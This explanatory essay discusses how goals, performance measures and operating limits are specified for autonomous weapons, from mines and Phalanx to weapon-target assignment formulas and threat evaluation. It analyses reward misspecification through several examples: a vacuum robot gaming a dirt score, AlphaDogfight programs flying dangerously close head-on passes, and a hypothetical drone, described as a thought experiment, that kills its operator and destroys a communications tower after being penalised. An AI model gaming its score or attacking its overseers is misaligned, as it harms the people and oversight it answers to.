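# Specifying goals, targets and operating limits for autonomous weapons

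## Describing a weapon as an agent: measure, environment, actuators and sensors

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some long-used weapons fit this definition, including buried mines and the radar-guided guns that warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used these systems mainly against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning and better sensors to widen the range of both targets and locations.

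When an autonomous weapon fires, no person selects the particular target, so people have to decide beforehand what would count as success, where the weapon will work, what it can sense and what it may do. Computer science has an established form for writing this down, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig set out in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook since the 1990s. The book centers on the idea of an agent, which is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat.

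Lawyers and philosophers use "agent" more strictly. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to the phrase "artificial agent" in a definition of weapons. In their sense, an agent can take responsibility for its choices, so the definition would cover only science-fiction machines. The textbook sense avoids this problem because it implies neither understanding nor responsibility.

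### The four-part description

Russell and Norvig ask the designer to specify four things before writing any program. The performance measure is the standard for scoring the results of the agent's actions. The environment is the part of the world in which the agent works, including people and other agents. The agent acts through its actuators and takes in information through its sensors.

Russell and Norvig's example is an automated taxi. Its performance measure rewards safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips, as well as profit. The environment includes roads, other traffic, pedestrians, police, customers and weather. The actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signals and horn, with a screen or a voice for the passengers. The sensors include cameras, radar, a speedometer and satellite positioning. Listing these raises questions that the order "drive people around" leaves open, such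 as whether the taxi will work where it snows and whether it will ever have to drive on the left. They note that the more restricted the environment, the easier the design problem, and much of the practice with autonomous weapons follows from this principle.

Environments also differ in four ways that matter for weapons. An environment is fully observable if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action. A chess program has the whole board as input, while a taxi has no sensor for what the driver ahead is about to do, so its environment is only partly observable. An environment is static if nothing changes while the agent computes its next move, as with a crossword, and changing otherwise.

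The environment may contain one agent or several. Russell and Norvig count something as a second agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising its own performance measure, whose value depends on what the first agent does. An opponent at chess is therefore an agent, while a tree at the roadside is not.

Finally, an environment is known if the designer understands what follows from each action. This is separate from observability. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while a newcomer to a video game may see the entire screen without knowing what the buttons do.

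War is difficult in all four respects. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, which is an example of partial observability. The survey also found that autonomy is feasible only if developers can state the task as a mathematical problem with a solution and somebody can map or model the environment in advance.

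An enemy works against the second condition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the dangers and concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries". In textbook terms, an adaptive adversary is a second agent whose measure is opposed to the weapon's.

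### Three existing weapons in the same form

| | Anti-vehicle mine | Phalanx ship-defence gun | Radar-seeking loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance measure** | Stopping enemy vehicles, or keeping them out of an area | Destroying incoming missiles before they reach the ship | Destroying enemy air-defence radars, or forcing them off the air |
| **Environment** | A stretch of ground and whoever crosses it while the mine is live | The air and sea around a ship, with friendly, hostile and civilian traffic | An area that may hold radars, their crews and people nearby |
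| **Actuators** | Explosive charge | Gun and its mount | Engine, control surfaces, warhead |
| **Sensors** | Fuze that responds to weight or another physical sign of a vehicle | Radar | Receiver for radar signals, navigation equipment |

The weapon can work without anyone writing these entries down. The mine's manufacturer builds the sensor and the firing rule into a single part, the fuze. A fuze that responds to weight cannot distinguish a military lorry from a loaded farm truck, so the environment is barely observable. The soldiers who lay the mine supply the rest of the description by choosing where to put it. If no one sets a time limit, the mine remains live after the front has moved and farmers have returned. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and that the humanitarian consequences led states to prohibit or restrict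 mines.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed as a ship's last defence against missiles. Sari writes that it went into production in 1978 and into service in 1980, and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once active, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without input from the crew. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the control system works out whether each radar contact is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the point being defended, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only contacts that are heading for that point at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust by hand. If several contacts qualify, guns of this class generally engage the most imminent threat first. A human operator supervises and can abort the attack.

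Those three quantities don't establish whether the object is a missile, or whether it is hostile. The calculation works because very little else flies straight at a warship at about that speed, so the weapon relies on its environment to rule out objects that its sensors can't distinguish from a hostile missile. Larger missile-defence systems often carry equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by sending a radio query and checking the reply, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found such equipment uncommon on close-in guns.

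Unlike the other two weapons, the third goes out to look for targets. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area, picks up radar emissions and dives on the source. It dates from the early 1990s and was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2017, loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and engage targets autonomously, and people set the flying time, area and target category in advance. The Harpy's receiver detects the radar signal but not the people standing beside the antenna. The radar crew is also an agent in the full textbook sense, since it can respond to the threat by switching off the radar.

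Much of each weapon's description is therefore in its hardware or instructions for use. The ICRC observes that forces typically use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out, and that operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. A fence around a minefield is in effect part of the weapon's specification, even though the written specification omits it.

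Under U.S. Department of Defense policy, a weapon's category can depend on the instructions its crew follows. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch and cannot tell the chosen ship from another of the same kind. The Department still classes them as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into a crowded strait, the classification no longer fits, although the missile has not changed.

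### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense and the ICRC provide two of the main definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Department's definition covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. The ICRC's covers weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention", meaning that a person activates the weapon and sensor information then triggers the force, based on a generalised target profile (the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon fires).

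The third definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the chair's text of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons with "functionally integrated" components, and it is able to identify, select and engage targets without its operator stepping in.

These definitions overlap so much that Lundgren and Wood treat the American and Red Cross versions as a single "standard view", but the differences matter in borderline cases. The ICRC gives mines as an example. The American wording fits mines equally well, but the Department excludes them from the directive. The chair's text covers only lethal systems, whereas the directive also covers non-lethal force. The chair's text also adds "identify" to the list of functions, so, read literally, it excludes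 a weapon that chooses among targets a person has identified. Sari argues that such readings put too much weight on the words joining the functions, and that the useful question is how the operator and the system divide the work.

The June wording, which applied "functionally integrated" only to the components, has since been replaced. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the phrase had described the whole combination of weapon and components. In the later negotiations, Israel complained that the phrase was ambiguous and potentially broad, and welcomed a replacement under which the components "operate together", along with the new words "with lethal force", according to a United Nations transcript. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted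 its report, including a characterisation of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The ICRC had already backed the draft characterisation in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), calling it workable and warning against narrowing it.

All the definitions depend on who picks the individual target. If a person does, the U.S. Department of Defense calls the weapon semi-autonomous. The same applies if the person picks a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a specific group. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects which members to engage. A weapon that does the latter is still within the characterisation of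 autonomous weapons.

The line is clear on paper but hard to apply to a case described in Just Security. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Somebody chose the formation, but it is unclear whether anybody chose the single tank now under a tree, which may not have belonged to it. The 2023 directive does not settle the question. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

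Lundgren and Wood also argue that the standard view is too broad, since it groups landmines with armed drones and could even include a chatbot that selects people online and sends them propaganda. They further object that because it refers to what a weapon "can" do, a broken weapon would fall outside any regulation that relied on it. They propose a base definition with the words "if properly functioning", to which users add the level of autonomy, the functions or the class of target, as their purpose requires. They consider lethality a poor criterion, because a system built to destroy objects can kill people when debris falls on a town.

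A broad definition does little harm when the task is specification, since a mine and a drone both need all four entries. A narrow definition can do more harm. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons. Mines, Phalanx and Harpy would not count as autonomous under that definition. The ministry has since softened the wording.

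### Software that advises

Decision-support systems recommend or rank targets for people but do not themselves apply force. They may use the same sensor data and recognition software as a weapon, but they differ in their actuators. A decision-support system sends its output to a screen, and a person has to act on it before anything happens. The ICRC leaves such tools outside its definition for that reason.

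Sari concludes from this distinction that autonomous weapons are legally weapons, so the rules on weapons apply to them. Sari also describes them as deployed platforms with far less computing capacity than a headquarters, which for the foreseeable future should perform only the last steps of target selection, such as comparing an object with a profile that people prepared earlier. The boundary may be harder to find in networks where many programs and weapons exchange data. Just Security cites the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps, and finds no obvious place for it in the Pentagon's categories.

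### The legal rules, and who writes which part

Any description of a weapon's task must comply with three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including steps to verify that the target is lawful. The ICRC stresses that these duties bind humans, who remain accountable for them whatever technical tasks a machine carries out.

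The American directive shows fairly clearly how several people contribute to the description at different times. Developers choose the sensors, the actuators and the software that selects targets, which together determine the settings available to anyone later. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless it belongs to one of a few exempt groups, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new approval if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures, a list that comes close to Russell and Norvig's four entries.

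Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against which class of target. They must keep to the uses for which others have designed, tested and approved it. The operator sets up, activates and supervises the weapon through an interface that must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Department also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition.

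The performance measure is the hardest entry to trace to an author. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements, including key performance parameters. But the directive defines a wrong result by what commanders or operators intended. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects they did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Developers must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the Department adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The directive does not specify how many missed threats would be acceptable to avoid one mistaken engagement.

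## Choosing what the system is scored on

In *Intelligent Agents*, the chapter of their textbook that introduces the four-part description, Russell and Norvig advise designers, as a general rule, to base performance measures on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. If its owner instead awards a point for every clean square at every moment, tipping the dirt out earns nothing. The owner can also deduct points for electricity use and noise.

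People often choose the worse measure because it is easier to take. In the first edition of the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) point out that weighing the dirt is simpler than determining how clean the floor is.

They also insist that the score depend on the state of the environment and never on the agent's own assessment of its success, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by wrongly assessing itself as successful. For weapons, this means someone has to establish what was hit independently of the weapon's software. Suppose a loitering munition misclassifies a bus as an armoured vehicle, hits it and logs one armoured vehicle destroyed. If testers take the score from that log, the mistake counts as a success, because the same faulty classification determines both the target and the recorded result.

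### A convoy and the people along its route

The users of a weapon that escorts a convoy want the convoy to arrive and no civilians to be harmed. If an engineer scores the weapon's behaviour, for example by counting the attackers it kills, a trip without an attack scores poorly. A weapon that fires on people at the roadside who may not be attackers can then outscore one that gets everyone through by taking a detour. Scoring the outcome the users want corrects this, because an uneventful trip gets full marks.

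The users' sentence is still not a measure, because it doesn't say when the convoy must arrive or how many lorries may break down on the way. "No civilian is harmed" might cover only people the weapon hits, or it might also cover people the attackers hit, or a village that loses its only bridge in the fighting. The two halves can also conflict, because the convoy would harm nobody if it never left the depot, but getting it through might require shooting that endangers civilians.

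Scoring the whole sentence as pass or fail makes matters worse, because losing one lorry then counts the same as a massacre, and after the first failure the score gives the system no reason to take further care. Scoring lorries and people separately avoids this, but someone then has to decide how many lorries a person is worth. Russell and Norvig describe a milder form of this problem in their automated taxi example, where some goals conflict and the designer has to trade them off.

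A weapon's software cannot act on a quantity it cannot estimate, and its sensors may never register a person behind a wall. Developers therefore give it a substitute for the intended measure, such as the number of people its camera detects near the aim point. Investigators can still apply the intended measure afterwards, using evidence that the weapon lacked. The substitute may match that measure closely in tests but differ from it in a place where people shelter indoors. AI researchers use the term reward misspecification when the quantity that developers train or program a system to maximise differs from the outcome they want.

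### How requirements become measures

Armed forces mostly choose what a system is scored on when they write procurement documents. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) gives guidance on this. Middleton wrote it for the STAT Center of Excellence, a US military centre that helps defence programmes design rigorous tests. Middleton uses "requirement" to mean a written statement of what a specific system needs to do. A measure is the quantity that testers record to judge whether the system does it.

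The Pentagon generally prefers performance specifications, which state the required results and how to verify them, to detail specifications, which prescribe materials and construction methods. Middleton asks that each requirement cover a single capability, have only one possible reading, state the conditions under which it applies, and be objectively verifiable.

The main example is an imaginary ground vehicle that travels with crewed vehicles, warns them of threats and jams enemy electronics. A weak requirement is that it must maintain its assigned formation position for 95% of manoeuvre operations. Middleton instead requires the vehicle to stay between a minimum and maximum distance from the nearest friendly vehicle, start and stop within ten seconds of its neighbour, and radio the reason whenever it is out of position.

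Middleton treats the measure the same way. The percentage of mission time spent in position would not show how far out of place the vehicle was, or why. It is more useful to record three things continuously: the vehicle's actual spacing, the spacing it perceives, and the status of its safety warnings. If the actual and perceived spacing differ, the vehicle has a perception problem. If the vehicle stopped for a real obstacle, it may have worked as intended. Recording actual and perceived spacing separately also guards against the self-marking error in the bus example.

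A second weak requirement tells the vehicle to employ "adequate" jamming on priority threats while "minimizing" the power it transmits. Middleton objects that "adequate" has no objective criterion and that the requirement doesn't specify how much jamming to give up for a reduction in power. The improved version sets upper and lower bounds on power, fixes how many threats the vehicle must handle at once, and refers to a table of threat priorities. A threat already within range takes precedence over one that is not, regardless of their priorities in the table, and orders from friendly forces override both the table and this rule. Whoever writes the requirement must now settle the trade-off between jamming and power in advance by choosing the bounds and filling in the table. Middleton's example leaves the table as a placeholder, "Table XX", and deciding how to rank the threats is a separate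 difficulty.

Defence testers sort measures into three categories. Measures of performance record what the system itself does, such as its speed or range. Measures of effectiveness record the military result of using it in its expected surroundings, and measures of suitability cover whether a force can keep it working. By Russell and Norvig's rule, the improved formation requirement is precise but measures the wrong thing, because it scores the vehicle's position rather than whether the crewed vehicles survive. Middleton's measure of effectiveness is closer to the purpose because it compares the vehicle's position with the best position for jamming, but a vehicle could hold that position perfectly while the force it screens takes heavy losses.

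It is reasonable to score a vehicle on something narrower than whether its force survives. Middleton wants measures that testers can observe directly, without complex calculation, and a buyer can hold a contractor to a distance in metres. A force's survival depends on much besides one vehicle, and testers would need many trials to isolate the vehicle's contribution. Middleton adds that the only existing measures for perceiving, reasoning and deciding were developed for people. Four years later, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises on testing during development, still described the measures for human-machine teamwork as neither comprehensive nor mature.

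### The assignment formula in missile defence

In missile defence the whole measure fits on one line. A defender with a limited stock of interceptors has to decide which to fire at which incoming threats, a task that operations researchers call weapon-target assignment. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, and Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, both start from the same standard objective, apart from the choice of letters:

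minimise Σ_i V_i Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

Here i numbers the threats and j the types of interceptor. V_i is the value of threat i, which we can read as the damage it will do if it gets through. p_ij is the chance that one interceptor of type j destroys threat i, so 1 − p_ij is the chance that it fails. The defender controls only x_ij, the number of interceptors of type j to fire at threat i, which must be a whole number and cannot exceed the stock.

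The symbol Π means "multiply". Multiplying the failure probabilities of all the interceptors fired at a threat gives the probability that the threat survives them all, which is 1 if none are fired. The symbol Σ means "add up", so the formula totals the values of all the threats, each weighted by its probability of getting through. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if interceptors succeed or fail independently. A decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the next, and the true risk is then higher than the formula gives.

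A defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and faces two threats with values 10 and 6. Firing one interceptor at each threat leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8. Firing both at the first threat leaves 10 × 0.25 + 6 = 8.5, so the defender should divide them. If the second threat's value is 4 instead, dividing them leaves an expected loss of 7 and firing both at the first leaves 6.5, so the defender should fire both at the first.

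| Allocation | Expected loss, values 10 and 6 | Expected loss, values 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor for each threat | **8** | 7 |
| Both at the first threat | 8.5 | **6.5** |
| Both at the second threat | 11.5 | 11 |

The top two rows swap places, although the missiles and the interceptors are the same. Firing the second interceptor at the first threat cuts that threat's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.25, which saves an expected 2.5. Firing it at the other threat saves, on average, half of that threat's value, so the two options are equal when that value is 5. If every shot has the same success chance p and V_1 is the larger value, the defender should divide the interceptors whenever V_2 is greater than (1 − p)V_1.

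The answer therefore depends on values that the formula does not supply, which Pytlak and colleagues treat as an input. They describe a repeating cycle of assessing threats, selecting targets, assigning weapons and evaluating the results. Threat assessment uses some models to classify each flying object and others to infer its intent from data such as its track and its distance from the defended zone.

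By the time the defender applies the formula, every object on the list is treated as a threat with a positive value. If the assessment has mistaken an airliner for a missile worth 6, shooting it down improves the score. Wreckage that falls on a town has no effect on the score. Faster computing fixes neither problem. The static problem, in which the defender assigns all the weapons at once, can now be solved exactly for more than 10,000 targets and weapons, but the solutions still depend on the values someone entered.

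### Scoring what the defence protects

Defenders usually assign values to the incoming weapons, but they can instead assign values to the places under attack. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) compared the two approaches and showed that they can lead to very different defences.

Scoring a defence on missiles destroyed can favour a different plan from scoring it on sites saved. Suppose two equally valuable sites each face two missiles, and one hit destroys a site. The defender has four interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying its target. Assigning one interceptor to each missile destroys two missiles on average, but a site survives only if both of its interceptors succeed, a chance of 0.25, so the defender saves 0.5 sites on average. Using all four interceptors to protect one site, two per missile, leaves the other undefended and lowers the average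 number of missiles destroyed to 1.5. However, the protected site survives with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so the average number of sites saved rises to about 0.56.

Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence. They argue that the usual approach is nearly useless against an attacker who sends several missiles at each site, because at least one will probably get through at every site. Scoring the system on a preferential defence requires better information, though, and may require better sensors, because the defender has to know where each missile will land. Without that knowledge, the defender can do no better than destroy as many of the most dangerous missiles as possible.

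The example also shows that a measure can match the stated aim and still leave something out. If the two sites are towns, their government may think it owes each of them some protection, but an expected total does not account for that obligation. Russell and Norvig raise the same issue with two vacuum cleaners that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing mediocre work all day and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. They compare this to choosing between an economy where everyone is moderately poor and one where some are rich and others destitute, and leave the answer to the reader.

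### Body counts in Vietnam

The best-known military measure to go wrong is the body count in the Vietnam War. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. There was no front line to show progress, so units counted bodies, and the counts affected officers' careers.

The people who reported body counts in Vietnam gained from high ones. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had held command there, and most of those who answered said that units often inflated the counts. Scoring by body count also gave soldiers little reason to ask who the dead were. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. Kevin Buckley reported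 in *Newsweek* in 1972 that one American official estimated that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians.

Even an accurate body count would not have measured whether the United States was achieving its aim in Vietnam, which was a South Vietnamese state that could survive. North Vietnam kept sending troops despite enormous losses.

### The AlphaDogfight simulations

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) staged the final of an eight-team contest between AI pilots in simulated one-against-one dogfights. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, won. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes the win to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. The program then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

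*Round One* (Center for Public Integrity, 2020) describes a program that would turn straight at its opponent, fire, and veer off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training are not normally allowed to face each other head-on or come within 500 feet. The rule prevents accidents and also has a combat purpose, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

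DeMay and colleagues report the results as kill ratios and describe no penalty for passing too close. Heron's program found a good solution for the score it was given. That score measured results, as Russell and Norvig recommend, so following their rule does not protect a designer who describes the desired state incompletely. The pilots' rule governs behaviour, and it reflected knowledge about collisions and wreckage that was missing from the kill ratio.

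The seriousness of the omission is debatable. The limits apply to training, and in a war a commander might willingly risk an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a crewed one. The programs also had perfect information about the state of the fight, which must have made such gunnery easier, and the organisers concede that this was unrealistic. The contest is good evidence that an optimiser will use any tactic the score does not penalise, but weaker evidence that head-on attacks are a mistake.

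DeMay and colleagues also explain why developers tend to return to scoring behaviour. They trained their own practice opponents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The simulation produced a true score only at the end of each fight, which gave the program very little guidance. One remedy, reward shaping, adds frequent small rewards for moves that experts consider good. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour and limits what the program can discover, because the developer has written part of the solution in advance. They preferred to start with easier tasks and move in stages towards the full fight.

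The work has since moved into real aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against crewed F-16s over California. The aircraft met nose to nose but came no closer than 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never needed to during the dogfights. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that such mock dogfights had become routine by 2026 and that the next step was combat beyond visual range.

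In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot in the cockpit who can switch back to human control. A month later, Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported that the X-62 had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a real T-38 jet. Aerospace America describes plans to progress from single combat to four-against-four fights, where complying with safety and training rules is one of the difficulties. DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, still says that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

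### A drone story that was a thought experiment

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Hamilton said a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused permission, according to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

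No such test took place. The Air Force denied having run one, and within days the society corrected its account of the talk to say that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The story is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

The story is a coherent illustration of reward misspecification if one grants some large assumptions. The drone's software would have to represent the operator as the source of the refusals, predict that an attack would end them, and be free to aim at its own side. A weapon that only compares radar contacts with a stored profile can do none of these things. The more useful detail is that the trainers add a penalty for the one harm they have just seen, and the drone finds another way to earn the same points.

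### Adding harms as penalties

Many engineers would still defend penalties, saying that if the score leaves out a harm, the designer should subtract it, as the owner of the vacuum cleaner does with noise. Norkin, for example, adds the cost of every interceptor fired to the expected loss. This works well when both quantities are sums of money.

The score needs a weight for civilian deaths. Suppose stopping a missile is worth V, and the designer sets a penalty W for shooting down an airliner. If a contact has probability q of being an airliner and is otherwise a missile, an interceptor that succeeds with probability p will on average save p(1 − q)V and incur a penalty of pqW. Firing therefore improves the score if (1 − q)V is greater than qW, regardless of the interceptor's reliability.

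With V = 6 and q = 0.1, the two sides balance at W = 54. If the designer enters 50, the weapon fires at a contact that has a one in ten chance of being an airliner, and if the designer enters 60, it holds fire. Rearranging the inequality shows that the weapon stops firing once q reaches V/(V + W), so choosing W sets this threshold whether or not the designer realizes it. Leaving the penalty out is equivalent to setting W to zero, and the weapon then fires however likely the contact is to be an airliner.

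This is a real argument for penalties, because a reviewer can ask whether one chance in ten is tolerable but can't review a weight that exists only as an engineer's habit. However, the check depends on an accurate estimate of q. If the recognition software reports one chance in a hundred when the true chance is one in five, the weapon will fire even with the penalty in force.

A more basic objection is that a high enough target value can outweigh any finite penalty. If W stays at 54 but the contact would be worth 600 if it were a missile, the weapon fires even when the contact is nine times more likely to be an airliner than a missile. With an infinite penalty, the weapon would never fire, because some doubt always remains. The law does not set a number in between, since the rule of proportionality contains no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. The rule of distinction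 is better represented by a fixed prohibition than by a penalty, because no advantage makes it lawful to direct an attack at civilians.

The mathematics can include limits of this kind. Norkin notes that a good total is not enough when a defender must hit certain targets with near certainty, and so caps the probability that each of them survives. The cap is a separate condition, so gains elsewhere in the sum cannot make up for breaking it. Norkin applies it to threats, but a designer could similarly cap the probability of hitting something that is not a threat. Somebody would have to choose that number as well.

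Norkin's treatment of cost suggests one way to leave the choice to a decision-maker. Instead of fixing a weight, an analyst can show the best achievable defence at each level of spending, so that the decision-maker sees how much defence each saving would sacrifice. Doing the same for levels of civilian risk would leave the judgement to a commander. But an interception may allow only seconds, so the commander would have to choose beforehand for a class of situations, without knowing the particular contact.

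If nobody in authority chooses the weight, a developer will, because the software needs one to run. The American directive does not prevent this, since it sets no acceptable level of unintended engagements. DoD warns in its guidebook that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. A contractor's engineer knows how the weight interacts with the recognition software but does not know the operation, while a commander usually knows the operation but not how the weight affects the software. It would make sense for military and legal authorities to state the tolerable chance of a mistaken engagement in words that a commander can defend, and for engineers to derive the weight from it.

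## Why "the most dangerous" does not settle which option to choose

Middleton's improved jamming requirement refers to a table of threat priorities that nobody has filled in, and the assignment formula for missile defence takes the value of each threat as given. The instruction "deal with the most dangerous first" supplies neither the priorities nor the values. It sounds precise because "most" picks out a single item, but a programmer would still need to know what to measure, and two officers who agree on the wording can mean different things by it.

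"The most dangerous option" can mean the object that threatens the defender most, such as one aircraft among several approaching a ship, or the action that would do the most damage, such as the heaviest of several possible strikes. The same five questions remain open in either case.

| | The object that threatens most | The action that does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous to whom?** | The ship, the convoy it escorts, or a town behind them | The enemy's forces, people nearby, or the side that fires |
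| **By when?** | In the next minute, or at any time today | On impact, or over the weeks that a bridge stays down |
| **How likely?** | Whether or not the object is probably hostile | Whether or not the strike will probably hit |
| **Compared with what?** | The other objects present, or a fixed standard | A smaller strike, or doing nothing |
| **After which response?** | Before or after the defender moves, jams or fires | Before or after the enemy repairs, disperses or retaliates |

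Suppose one strike would do damage 100 with probability 0.3, and another would do damage 40 with probability 0.9. The first has the higher maximum, but the second does more damage on average, 36 against 30. If the enemy can repair three-quarters of the second strike's damage within a day and none of the first's, the first does more lasting damage on average, 30 against 9. Specifying which of these measures to use would still not make damage the right thing to maximise, because a heavier strike may break the rule of proportionality where a lighter one would not.

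Air-defence researchers have worked on the first reading for decades, under the name of threat evaluation.

### Capability, intent and proximity

Threat evaluation means deciding which objects on a radar picture intend harm and ranking them by the threat they pose. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of the field for ground-based air defence, calls it a poorly defined process, unlike the well-documented problem of assigning weapons afterwards. The review divides threat into capability (the object's ability to damage what the defender is protecting) and intent (its will to do so). *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence science agency, treats proximity as a separate component.

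Hammond also writes that danger is "not an absolute concept", because it depends on the mission and defences of whoever faces it. The same aircraft can be a high priority for one ship and a low priority for another. Designers can account for this by calculating a separate threat value for each pair of attacker and defended place, as the ground-based system in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* does for aircraft.

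Proximity partly answers the question "by when?". Software can use an object's position and velocity to calculate its closest point of approach, where it will pass nearest to the ship, and the time it will take to get there. If two equally destructive objects have the same closest point, Hammond ranks the one that will reach it sooner as the greater threat. The calculation assumes that neither side changes course, although an attacker may well do so.

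An object's capability is fairly easy to assess once the defender knows what type of object it is. Nobody can observe intent, so software has to infer it from what sensors can detect, such as the object's heading, altitude and recent manoeuvres, whether its weapon-guidance radar is on, and whether it answers a request to identify itself. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) lists speed as a sign of both capability and intent, so a program that simply added a capability score to an intent score would count an aircraft's speed twice.

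Roux and van Vuuren argue that better sensors do not remove the difficulty of inferring intent. A tracking program can look for the next radar return close to the last one, because an aircraft can travel only so far in a second. Evidence of intent has no such limit. It might be a change of course now or an enemy deployment last week, and it can be relevant in ways that no one listed beforehand. Developers also lack good models of how human purposes produce behaviour.

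Much of the technical literature therefore assumes that the hardest step, determining intent, has already been done. In a simulation from *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), a nearby cargo aircraft that intends to attack ranks well above a far more lethal but distant fighter. The ranking is sensible, but the program receives the cargo aircraft's intention as an input, while a real defender would see only a cargo aircraft coming closer.

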